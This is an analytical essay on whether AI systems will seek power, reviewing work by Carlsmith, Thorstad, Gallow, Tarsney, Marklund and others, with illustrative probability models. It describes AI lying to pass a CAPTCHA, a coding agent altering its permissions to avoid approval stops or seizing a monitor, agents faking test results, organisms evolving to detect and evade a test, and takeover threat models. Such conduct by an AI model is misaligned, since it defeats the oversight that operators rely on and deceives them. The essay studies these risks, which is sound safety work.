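Language models first learn to predict text, much of it written by people, and some of that text is about ambition, blackmail, coups and machines that refuse to be switched off. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the goals of the people they imitate, and that some models change their output to match AI systems described in their training data. They also recount how an early version of GPT-4 reasoned that it shouldn't reveal it was a robot, then told a person that it needed help with a CAPTCHA because of a visual impairment. The lie served the model's task, but a character in a story might say the same thing, so either calculation or imitation could explain it.

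One way to tell a planner from an imitator is to change what is at stake. A planner should stop resisting shutdown if resistance no longer helps its goal, while an imitator's behavior should depend more on the role and the setting. Even with nothing to gain, an imitator might resist shutdown in a scene that reads like a story about a rogue computer, but accept it when it is presented as routine maintenance.

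In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tracked instrumental reasoning through the training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model. They gave 16 saved versions of the model the same 76 scenarios about topics such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deception, and had another model judge whether each answer contained such reasoning.

| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
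|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 12% |

A quarter of the answers contained such reasoning before the model had any reinforcement learning, as we would expect if the model learned it by imitation. The share later fell, which is evidence that more training toward a goal does not necessarily produce more such reasoning. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may have narrowed the model's output to patterns that earn reward on those problems.

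The exact percentages are uncertain. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, which could have hidden reasoning in longer ones. The model also only wrote about these actions and didn't have to carry them out.

A model can at least start a large bid for power by imitation, because its training text contains plans for coups and takeovers. Carrying out such a plan is harder, since the model would have to stay in the role it is imitating for thousands of steps and deal with events that no text describes. A model that later learned to handle long tasks could carry out more of the plan, and its goal might then come from a role taken from fiction.

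### Power that pays within one task

A system whose goal ends with its task, like the coding agent with a day's work, still gains from avoiding interruption until the task is done. A system that avoids interruption for this reason is seeking power through planning, even though it plans no further ahead than the end of the task.

Suppose a coding agent must stop for approval 40 times in an eight-hour job, and each stop takes two minutes. It could instead spend ten minutes changing its permissions so that it never has to stop. This saves 70 minutes if done at the start, and it saves some time whenever more than five stops remain. If the stops are evenly spaced, the agent has to look only a little over an hour ahead for the change to be worthwhile.

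We should therefore expect short-sighted agents to seek practical things, such as passwords, extra computing time or control of a monitor that keeps interrupting them. How often they do so should depend on the obstacles in the task. Carlsmith thinks myopic agents are more likely to give up power once they have finished with it. But an agent that has delivered its code has no reason to spend time restoring the old permissions, so the access may remain open for the next agent.

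An agent with only a day to work rarely has time for a large bid for power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss Sharadin's argument that accumulating extreme power doesn't generally promote a goal better than accumulating a moderate amount. This is persuasive for a goal like finishing one program. They reply that extreme power would help with open-ended goals, such as maximizing pleasure without limit. They add that an agent able to do many things at once may also seek power, even when more direct methods work better. This applies to short tasks too, since a coding agent can look for more computers while its tests run.

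A short deadline is a weaker safeguard against a fast agent. Carlsmith adds that a time limit depends on a reliable clock, and an AI might find a way to stop and restart its own clock.

### Can short-term systems do most useful work?

If short-term systems are safer, it matters whether anyone needs long-term ones. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that most of AI's value will come from systems with short-term goals. They count a goal as short-term if people can judge the resulting work on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. Developing a company's ten-year strategy is a long-term goal, because nobody can be confident that the strategy works until they have tried it.

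They accept that someone may build a powerful AI with long-term goals. To take control, however, it would have to defeat people who have powerful short-term AI on their side. They think this requires that, in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals are powerful, and they doubt this for several reasons:

- The world is chaotic, so beyond some distance into the future, extra intelligence hardly improves predictions. Weather forecasting is their model. They also cite Swedish army tests, in which the future heads of large companies scored lower on average than future doctors.
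- Long-term training is difficult. If each step might lead to a dead end, the chance of getting useful feedback falls exponentially with the number of steps.
- Systems trained on separate short tasks don't sacrifice one task for the next. A text predictor that maximized its total score over its own output might repeat "blah" forever, accepting a few bad predictions at first because the rest would be easy. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training scored it on predicting each next word of human text.

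One commenter on the AI Alignment Forum copy of *AI will change the world but won’t take it over* objects that the argument from chaos applies to systems that stay within bounds, whereas resources and technology accumulate, so a planner's early advantage can grow. Another points out that long-term AI might need only a slight advantage for nearly everyone to adopt it.

A third commenter described how training could turn short-term systems into long-term ones. In the commenter's example, coding agents fake their test results, and developers find out weeks later and train against it. This penalizes short-sighted agents that took the easy reward, but not far-sighted ones that behaved well while waiting for a better opportunity. If 5% of the systems are far-sighted at the start and the training removes 90% of the others, the far-sighted share rises to about 34%. Edelman, posting as benedelman,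 replied that businesses would act once such failures hurt their profits. He also conceded that extracting short-term modules from a long-term system, which the essay had offered as another way to do without long-term AI, would probably be extremely hard.

Barak and Edelman argue convincingly that short-term systems can do a great deal, but less convincingly that developers won't go on to build long-term ones. Their essay says reinforcement learning has had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. By October 2026, Alparslan and colleagues were describing one form of it as widely used to train reasoning models.

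### Long plans from short calls

Another participant in the forum discussion argued that developers seemed to know only how to build "tasky" systems, which do one well-defined thing, run for a limited time and keep nothing in memory afterwards. A single call to a language model can fit that description even when the product built around it does not. Scaffolding, software that calls a model repeatedly, can save the model's notes and carry out its actions. Ngo and colleagues cite AutoGPT, an early example that let users turn a chat model into an agent that set goals and made plans in text.

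Barak and Edelman prefer a company with AI engineers and a human chief executive who provides the long-term strategy. Carlsmith shows how developers could automate the executive as well without building a far-sighted model. One model proposes plans, another predicts their effect on long-term earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plans into tasks. The whole system plans strategically to maximize the company's earnings, even though none of the individual models is trying to do so.

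The warehouse robot's choice works the same way. One model could predict the total discounted value of each action, which at γ = 0.9 is 1 for accepting shutdown and 9 for resisting. A second model that does no planning could then pick the action with the higher value, so the robot would resist. In an MDP, always choosing the action with the best immediate reward plus accurately predicted later reward is optimal over the long term, even though each choice requires looking only one step ahead.

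A team of models can also be more reliable than its members. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 50-step plan about 8% of the time. If three such models vote on every step and make independent mistakes, the majority is right on 99.3% of steps, and the team completes the plan about 70% of the time. Copies of one model are likely to share many mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

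Testing models one call at a time could miss long-term power-seeking by the composite system they belong to. But much of that system's plan is in notes and messages, which people can read or delete. People can also do some of the modules' work themselves. Carlsmith considers this a useful check, though he expects competition to push slow humans out. Unlike a system that seeks power out of habit, a composite system can find new plans and accept years of losses, so it is much better suited to a large bid for power. It seeks power by ordinary calculation, and the theorems about far-sighted agents can apply to it even if they apply to none of its parts.

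### The human example

People are far from optimal, yet they constantly seek money, status and security, so ordinary power-seeking doesn't require near-perfect optimization. But people rarely attempt total control, which Carlsmith attributes largely to their circumstances. Most people are about as capable as their peers, face laws and resistance, and have ethical objections to many ways of gaining power. An AI far more capable than everyone around it would lack the first restraint and might lack the others.

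Human power-seeking may also be weak evidence about AI systems, because evolution often favored people who sought power. AI developers can select against power-seeking, and Carlsmith allows that this might not be very hard if they try.

The largest human bids for power have relied on armies, political parties and companies. Their leaders had limited foresight and ability, but they could draw on the work of thousands of people. Such organizations resemble the composite systems more than they resemble a lone brilliant planner.

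Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, some because they had learned to associate power over others with getting what they want. Hardly anyone has had that opportunity, so there is little evidence either way.

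## From an incentive to a probability of dangerous behavior

An AI system could come to seek power by calculation, habit or imitation. A risk estimate also needs to put a number on how often that happens and how far it goes. Thorstad divides the usual argument into three claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

- Power would help an agent reach its goal, for a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue power.
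- A wide range of agents would pursue so much power that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The case for AI catastrophe depends on the last claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Most people want to be paid, far fewer would rob a bank, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most don't find world domination appealing.

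Planning horizon affects whether power would help an agent, because power is useless if it arrives after the last date the agent cares about. Optimization strength affects this too, since an unskilled agent can do less with any power it gains, but it matters most to whether the agent pursues power, because the agent has to notice the option and judge it worthwhile. Pursuing power on a catastrophic scale is much more demanding. Unlike a minor grab that helps the agent within one task, taking control from humanity would need a long plan, and the agent could lose everything if it failed. Minor grabs by weak or short-sighted systems are therefore good evidence that such systems pursue power, but not that they would do so on a catastrophic scale.

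### How misaligned would an agent have to be?

A common informal argument is that developers will deploy misaligned agents, meaning agents with goals people don't want them to have, and that these agents will seek to disempower humanity. Thorstad objects that an agent that values green tea slightly too much is also misaligned. To be a threat, an agent would have to care far too little about humans being disempowered, or value something else so much that a feasible amount of it would outweigh the harm. He accepts that smaller failures happen. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. But he says no one has shown that such failures will become large enough to pose this threat.

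The best reply is that how large the flaw in an agent's goal must be depends on the agent's capability. Suppose an agent gives harm to people a tenth of its proper weight. It will cause harm whenever its gain is more than a tenth of what the harm should count for. An agent with few options may never meet such a case, while a more capable agent with the same values may meet one every day. More also becomes "feasible" as capability grows, so the same flaw can become catastrophic.

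Thorstad makes a related objection to the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which is that showing that an agent that aims to take over would resist shutdown does not show that any agent has that aim. He allows that the argument would work if agents regarded disempowering humanity as necessary for avoiding shutdown. Whether they would see it as necessary depends largely on their planning horizon. An agent with a day's work left only has to stop one operator from switching it off that day, whereas an agent with plans for the next century has to deal with everyone who might switch it off in that time, which could require far more power.

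Thorstad also doubts that agents could easily have had the permuted goals that the theorems count. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but he was never equally likely to turn out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of permutations that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him more likely to be one. Counting only the goals that fit an agent's training, as Krakovna and Kramar do, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

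### What random goals predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's goals are drawn at random from all possible goals, and asks what the agent would probably choose.

Like Thorstad, Gallow separates the value of having something from the wisdom of pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help him reach his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take time he would rather keep and he might fail. Some reply that a superintelligence could get rich at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't know an agent's costs without knowing its desires. An agent that wants above all to calculate digits of π may not want to interrupt its calculations to conquer anyone. This answer is only partly convincing, because skill reduces the time and risk a plan involves, whatever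 the agent wants, but it doesn't remove an agent's objection to the plan itself.

In Gallow's model, the agent's goal gives a random score to every complete way the world could turn out, including the agent's own choices. The scores are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. Gallow proves that in a one-off choice, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone.

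Biases appear when there are more options or later choices. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. An option with many possible results has an expected value close to the average, because good and bad results partly cancel out. The spread of its expected value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. That square root is 1 for an option with one certain result, 0.71 for a coin flip and 0.5 for four equally likely results. The certain option is therefore more often the best or the worst of several. The bias can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, the agent chooses among three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

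Gallow also finds a bias toward choices that allow more choices later, much like the tendency in the theorems of Turner and colleagues. This bias can favor risking death over staying safe. In one of his examples, the agent can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Other things equal, the bias favors playing, because only playing can lead to another choice.

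Gallow adds that a choice can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly ever choose either. His guaranteed minimum probability for any option in a one-off choice also falls quickly as options are added. With n options it is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three options and about two in a million for twenty. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

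We cannot infer how often power-seeking plans are best from his even odds between two options. Suppose an agent has 100 possible plans, all equally likely to be the best, and 90 of them begin with acquiring better computers. In any pair of plans, each is equally likely to be the better one, yet the best plan begins with acquiring computers 90% of the time. The probability that the best plan seeks power depends on how many good plans involve gaining power, which varies with the environment.

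The independent scores are also unrealistic, because most goals treat similar worlds similarly. An agent that wants digits of π would presumably value them whether or not it had seized a data center first, and this makes resources more useful than they are in the model. In an online exchange, Gallow asked critics of his distribution which one he should use instead. The challenge is fair, because the conclusion depends on the distribution. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger when an action offers more choices later but also leaves more to chance.

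The third bias he finds is toward keeping one's present desires, which he considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions the claim that power would help an agent, arguing that this claim depends on an account of what it means to promote a goal.

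### Why stronger agents are easier to predict

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney gets a more favorable result. In his framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if it makes available everything the other does and more. Some options let the agent do better whatever its goals are, as extra money or computing power might. Nearly every agent that maximizes expected utility would choose such an option, and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

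Most real choices involve trade-offs, and many of these can't be ranked by power. Applying Tarsney's proof to ten possible outcomes shows why. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each.

| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 25% |
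|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | 100% chance of success | 92% |
| Reach one good outcome | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers to make the good outcome more likely. We can't predict the choice without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. An expected-utility maximizer can do no better than to have it. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in what an agent can bring about changes its expected utility only slightly. Tarsney expects nearly absolute power to tempt most such agents, unless their prospects are already very good without it or seeking it would require great sacrifices. But in a world of many rivals, where no agent can hope to get close to absolute power and seeking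 power is risky, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents will do.

How well instrumental convergence predicts an AI's behavior therefore depends on how capable the AI is. A moderately capable AI considering a bid for power must usually weigh some extra control against the risk of losing what it has, and agents with different goals will weigh these differently. As an AI's chance of success approaches certainty, making the bid is almost the same as simply choosing absolute power, and the details of the AI's goal matter less.

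Even absolute power need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

Tarsney thinks the most interesting case to calculate is one where an agent has a limited chance of success and would lose a lot if it failed. He leaves this to later work because the answer depends on assumptions about the agent's goals and the risks it would face.

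### When an attempt is worth making

A simple model shows how the answer varies with those assumptions. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Give a successful bid for power a value of 1 and a failed one a value of 0, and let v be the value the agent places on leaving things as they are. If the bid succeeds with probability p, it is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

The agent therefore tries when p is greater than v. The share of agents that try depends on how v varies among them. The table compares three possibilities: v is spread evenly between 0 and 1, v is spread evenly between 0.85 and 0.95, or v is in that second range for 90% of agents and spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the other 10%.

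| Chance of success, p | v spread evenly | v near 0.9 | 90% near 0.9, the rest spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% try | 0% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 54% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 100% | 99.5% |

If v is spread evenly, attempts increase steadily with capability, and attempts by weak systems provide some warning. If v is always close to 0.9, no agent makes an attempt at p = 0.8 and every agent does at p = 0.95. We could then infer nothing about behavior at p = 0.95 from a perfect record of good behavior at p = 0.8.

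The value of v depends on what the agent stands to gain and lose. If it values the present at 10, success at 12 and failure at 0, rescaling these values so that failure is 0 and success is 1 gives v = 10/12, or about 0.83. If it values failure at 9 instead, v falls to 1/3. An agent can therefore refuse to attempt a takeover when it could lose everything, but still try to get extra permissions when it has little to lose. With failure back at 0, an agent that valued success at 1,000 would have a v of 0.01 and would make the attempt even if success were very unlikely. Goals that can absorb unlimited resources are therefore more dangerous than goals that are easy to satisfy.

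An agent that prefers its present situation to success has a v above 1 and never tries, however good its chances. Thorstad, for example, would refuse to rob a bank even if he could get away with it. An agent that expects its developers to delete it tomorrow may have almost nothing to lose, so its v is close to 0 and even a tiny chance of success is enough for it to try. Better monitoring lowers p, and better prospects for an AI that cooperates raise v.

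### From the decision to the event

The threshold applies only to agents that have thought of the option and care about its results. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith groups the requirements for a rational takeover attempt into the ability to plan, goals of the right kind, and incentives that favor takeover. He also assumes that the AI sees some realistic chance of success and judges that chance fairly well.

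We can add these requirements to the model by multiplying probabilities. The next table does this for three imaginary systems, using the even spread of v. Its numbers are illustrative.

| | Weak system | Middling system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the option | 5% | 40% | 90% |
| Cares about outcomes that late | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Tries, given both | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| **Makes an attempt** | 0.05% | 4.8% | 32% |
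| Carries out the plan, given an attempt | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| **Succeeds** | 0.0025% | 1.4% | 19% |

Attempts are about 650 times as common in the strong system as in the weak one, and successes are about 7,800 times as common, although no single row changes by more than a factor of 18. Successes increase more than attempts because the chance of success affects both whether the agent tries and whether the attempt works.

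These results depend heavily on v. If every agent's v were between 0.85 and 0.95, none of the three systems would ever try. The results also depend on how accurately an agent estimates its chance of success. If the weak system estimated its chance at 60% when it was really 5%, it would make an attempt 0.6% of the time, 12 times as often as before, and 95% of its attempts would still fail.

Multiplying the rows also assumes that they are independent within each column, which they probably aren't. An agent whose goal extends decades ahead has more reason to look for ways to gain power, so it is more likely to notice one. If so, the table understates how often attempts happen.

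### Many copies and many chances

A propensity too small to show up in testing can still matter when a system is in wide use. If an agent makes an attempt with probability 0.001 at each of 1,000 independent chances, the probability of at least one attempt is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Over 10,000 independent chances, the weak system in the table would have about a 99% probability of making at least one attempt and about a 22% probability of succeeding at least once. That assumes nobody reacts to the failures. If developers noticed the first failed attempt and prevented any more, the probability of a success would be about 5%, because the first attempt would have to work.

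Copies of one model are not independent, however. A propensity of 0.001 could mean that any copy makes an attempt at one in a thousand opportunities, or that one trained model in a thousand has a goal that always leads to an attempt. In the second case, running 1,000 copies of one model still leaves a 99.9% chance that none of them tries. But if one copy tries, they all do, and together they may be much more likely to succeed than any one copy alone. Developers may also have no time to learn from a simultaneous attempt, as they could from scattered failures.

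### Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate multiplies six probabilities in the same way, each conditional on the premises before it. How capable a system must be to pose a danger affects most of these probabilities, though not all in the same direction.

The table gives his figures next to three illustrative sets. The "low bar" column covers the first systems barely capable enough to be dangerous, and the "high bar" column covers systems that outperform people at nearly everything. The last column combines the availability of the weaker systems with the behavior of the stronger ones.

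| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Low bar | High bar | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than attractive ones that don't | 40% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Some deployed systems seek power with high impact | 65% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
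| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 10% | 70% | 70% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Product** | about 5% | 0.6% | 12% | 23% |

The mixed column has the highest risk, but it describes no actual system. People make this mistake when they argue that even a moderately capable AI could do great harm, conclude that dangerous AI will arrive soon, and then take its probability of power-seeking from arguments about superintelligence. A consistent estimate uses the same system in every row. The low-bar figure leaves out the risk from stronger systems, which would probably follow and would need their own estimate.

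Carlsmith gives several reasons to lower the misalignment and power-seeking terms for weaker systems. People can more easily anticipate and correct what these systems do. Weaker systems also have more trouble getting, keeping and using power, which gives them more reason to cooperate and make do with what people provide. The third premise is about how systems behave in the situations they will actually encounter, so a weak system can be safe in this sense even if its goals are bad. It may stop being safe when it gains a new ability, such as breaking into bank accounts.

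The fourth premise also depends partly on the systems' time horizons. It requires more than $1 trillion of damage, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He doubts it partly because the systems' time horizons and capabilities might be limited, and because people will probably have seen smaller failures first and responded to them.

He warns against putting much weight on the exact numbers. When he tried low and high probabilities for each premise, their product ranged from about 1% to 40%. His 65% estimate for the first premise dates from 2021 and now looks much too low.

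### Frequent early failures

Carlsmith expects that, if power-seeking is a real problem, comparatively weak systems will show it first, in what he calls "warning shots". Weak systems misjudge what people will notice, so they are more likely to misbehave where someone will catch and correct them. They are also less able to turn a small gain into a large one. In the model, 95% of the weak system's attempts fail, and the attempts most likely to be worthwhile are minor ones where the system loses little by failing. Early failures could therefore be common but do little damage.

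If failures later dropped, it would be hard to tell whether developers had fixed the problem or the systems had learned which attempts people would detect. Carlsmith suggests that a system may need very similar awareness to see the benefits of power and to see the danger of getting caught. If so, the period of clumsy attempts could be short or might not happen.

A system can learn to pass a test without becoming safe, even if it is far too weak to deceive anyone on purpose. Carlsmith recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Ofria measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any that were faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop copying themselves during it. When he randomized the test to prevent this, they evolved to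 sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them still passed.

### Does better understanding make AI safer?

Capability may also reduce misalignment, because more capable systems understand instructions better. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumors to run more trials. Thorstad presented this case to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim. It refused to consider the plan, on the grounds that its goal would be to end suffering and save lives. Thorstad argues that we shouldn't expect a superintelligence to understand its instructions less well than a chatbot does. He also expects systems to learn the wrong goals less often as they train in a wider range of environments.

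Carlsmith agrees that AI systems will probably understand what people want, since they must do so to be useful, but he thinks the harder problem is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. He gives the example of agents trained to get bananas in an environment where success depends on understanding people. They might learn exactly what people mean by good behavior, and behave well whenever someone rewards them with bananas, but still care only about bananas.

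If an agent adopts the goal its developers intended, understanding that goal better makes it less likely to want a takeover. But if it has some other goal, understanding people better makes a takeover more likely to succeed and helps the agent tell what testers are looking for.

The illustrative model shows how large the benefit would have to be. Suppose the earlier table describes only systems with goals that conflict with people's. Attempts by these systems are about 650 times as common in the strong column as in the weak one, so the share of systems with such goals would have to fall by the same factor to keep the overall rate from rising. If that share fell from 20% to 2%, the overall rate of attempts would still rise from 0.01% to about 0.65%. If v were close to 0.9 for all of these systems, however, even the strong system would make no attempts, with or without a reduction in bad goals.

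GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that language models won't take instructions as literally as the machine in Russell's story. But GPT-4o was only answering in a conversation, where it had nothing to gain from the plan. Its refusal also doesn't show that it shares people's goals, since a model that merely knew which answer people wanted would refuse too.

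## Proofs that catastrophe begins only above some capability level

In the attempt-threshold model, a capable agent becomes dangerous by deciding to take power, but it could also do great harm by pursuing a slightly wrong objective too well. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which an agent that knows its environment thoroughly produces catastrophic outcomes under almost any objective people could realistically specify, while an agent that behaves at random does little harm. Researchers had already seen milder versions of this pattern in experiments.

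### Two earlier experiments

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated environments with nine rewards that differed from what the designers wanted. They made the agents more capable by giving them larger networks, longer training, finer control over their actions or clearer observations. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned more of the specified reward and less of the true one. In four, the true reward dropped suddenly at some level of capability.

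In one environment, the agent controlled some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged their cars into the traffic. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This kept the highway clear and the average speed high but made the average commute much longer. The specified and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the settings, so checking the correlation would not have revealed the problem.

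Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train a chatbot to score well on it. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments, then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the answers with the large model.

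The true score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured optimization by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the true score follows

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Best-of-n sampling means generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. The researchers chose the first formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

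By this formula, the score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. If the peak came at about 150 answers, the score would fall below its starting level only with more than about 24 million. If the formula holds that far, best-of-n sampling therefore needs a very large number of answers to do serious harm.

The language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimize more than the one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In this experiment, how hard the researchers optimized against the proxy mattered much more than the model's size.

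Choosing answers with higher proxy scores lowers the true reward only if the proxy makes worse errors than random noise, such as greatly overrating a few rare answers. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are both normally distributed, choosing higher-scoring answers always raises the expected true reward, though by less than the proxy predicts.

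### What counts as catastrophe

None of these experiments ended in anything like a catastrophe, and outcomes that fall from a peak can still leave people better off than before. Marklund and colleagues therefore needed to define how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe.

In their model, a designer has a true reward function, which scores each possible outcome between −1 and 1. The agent instead maximizes a proxy. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning that it scores only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about. An objective that scored the actions themselves, such as by how closely they imitate a person's, would not be consequentialist. The proxy is also fixed, meaning that the designer chooses it before the agent learns about its environment. A very capable agent knows exactly what each of its policies would lead to and picks the one whose outcome scores highest on the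 proxy.

Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two ignorant ones. The first knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes, like a robot run by an untrained neural network, which would probably fall over. The best expected true reward it can get is the "contemporary value". The second knows its environment perfectly but maximizes a reward function unrelated to the designer's. The best expected true reward it can get is the "primordial value". Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two values.

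In Pac-Man, pressing buttons at random is different from picking a random outcome and reliably bringing it about. Similarly, a robot that picks a random arrangement of the world and achieves it does far more damage than one that acts at random and falls over.

### The information a safe objective needs

The main theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if a very capable agent is to stay above the safety threshold:

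bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D(t, b)

Here t is the safety threshold, and b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that the second ignorant agent gets. D(t, b) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that does so with probability b:

D(t, b) = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))

The remaining term, p, measures how attainable outcomes are. In each environment the agent might face, a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome with some maximum probability. Averaging this maximum over the environments gives one number for each outcome, and p is the largest of these numbers.

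Marklund and colleagues illustrate the proof with a simple case, to which we add numbers. Suppose every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. One outcome in a thousand is safe. One outcome in a million is attainable, and nobody knows which when the designer writes the proxy. However, 99% of policies lead to safe outcomes, because most unskilled behavior leads to ordinary results. The contemporary value is then 0.99 and the primordial value 0.001. Here the bound can omit the standard deviation, so b is 0.001.

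With a safety threshold of 0.9, D is about 8.5 bits, and the proxy must contain at least 8.5 million bits. The same inequality limits how well the agent can do if the proxy contains fewer bits.

| Information in the proxy | Very capable agent's chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 100,000 bits | at most 3% |
| 1 million bits | at most 17% |
| 5 million bits | at most 60% |
| 8.5 million bits | at most 90% |
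| 9.8 million bits | at most 99% |

An agent that picks a policy at random is safe 99% of the time, while a very capable agent with a million bits of guidance is safe at most 17% of the time.

Suppose the outcomes are sorted into a million groups, and exactly one group will turn out to be attainable. The agent picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. Since the designer doesn't know which group it will be, the proxy must score a safe outcome highest in about 90% of the groups. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 10 bits of information, or about 8.5 if the pick only has to be safe 90% of the time. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group doesn't help identify safe outcomes in the others, so the required bits add up across the million groups.

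Planning horizon affects how attainable outcomes are, although it does not appear in the theorem. Suppose an outcome is a sequence of observations, and the agent can bring about each observation it wants with probability one half. It then has about a one in a million chance of achieving a particular 20-step sequence, and about a one in a trillion chance for a 40-step sequence. If nothing else changes, the minimum size of the proxy grows from about a megabyte to more than a terabyte. By this reasoning, an objective that covers only a short task is much easier to make safe.

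A megabyte of information about people's preferences is a small requirement, but Marklund and colleagues expect realistic requirements to be far larger. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem's practical importance depends on these figures, which are rough guesses.

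### A useful limit on capability

Marklund and colleagues' second main result, Goldilocks' Law, is that a little optimization can help even when a lot would be catastrophic. They start with an agent that chooses at random among the best uninformed policies, then let it move toward policies with higher proxy reward. The agent maximizes λ times its expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from its starting distribution, so a larger λ means more optimization pressure. It therefore multiplies each policy's original probability by e^(λ × proxy reward) and rescales the total to 1, which is the Boltzmann rule with a temperature of 1/λ.

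To illustrate their rule, suppose almost half of an agent's policies have a true reward of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0, and almost half have a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1. One policy in a million exploits a loophole and has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 10.

| Optimization pressure, λ | Chance of using the loophole | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
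| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 54% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.005 |

At first, the proxy steers the agent toward the better of the two ordinary results. As λ grows, the loophole's very high score outweighs its rarity. A developer who raised λ in steps of 0.5 would see two improvements and then a collapse.

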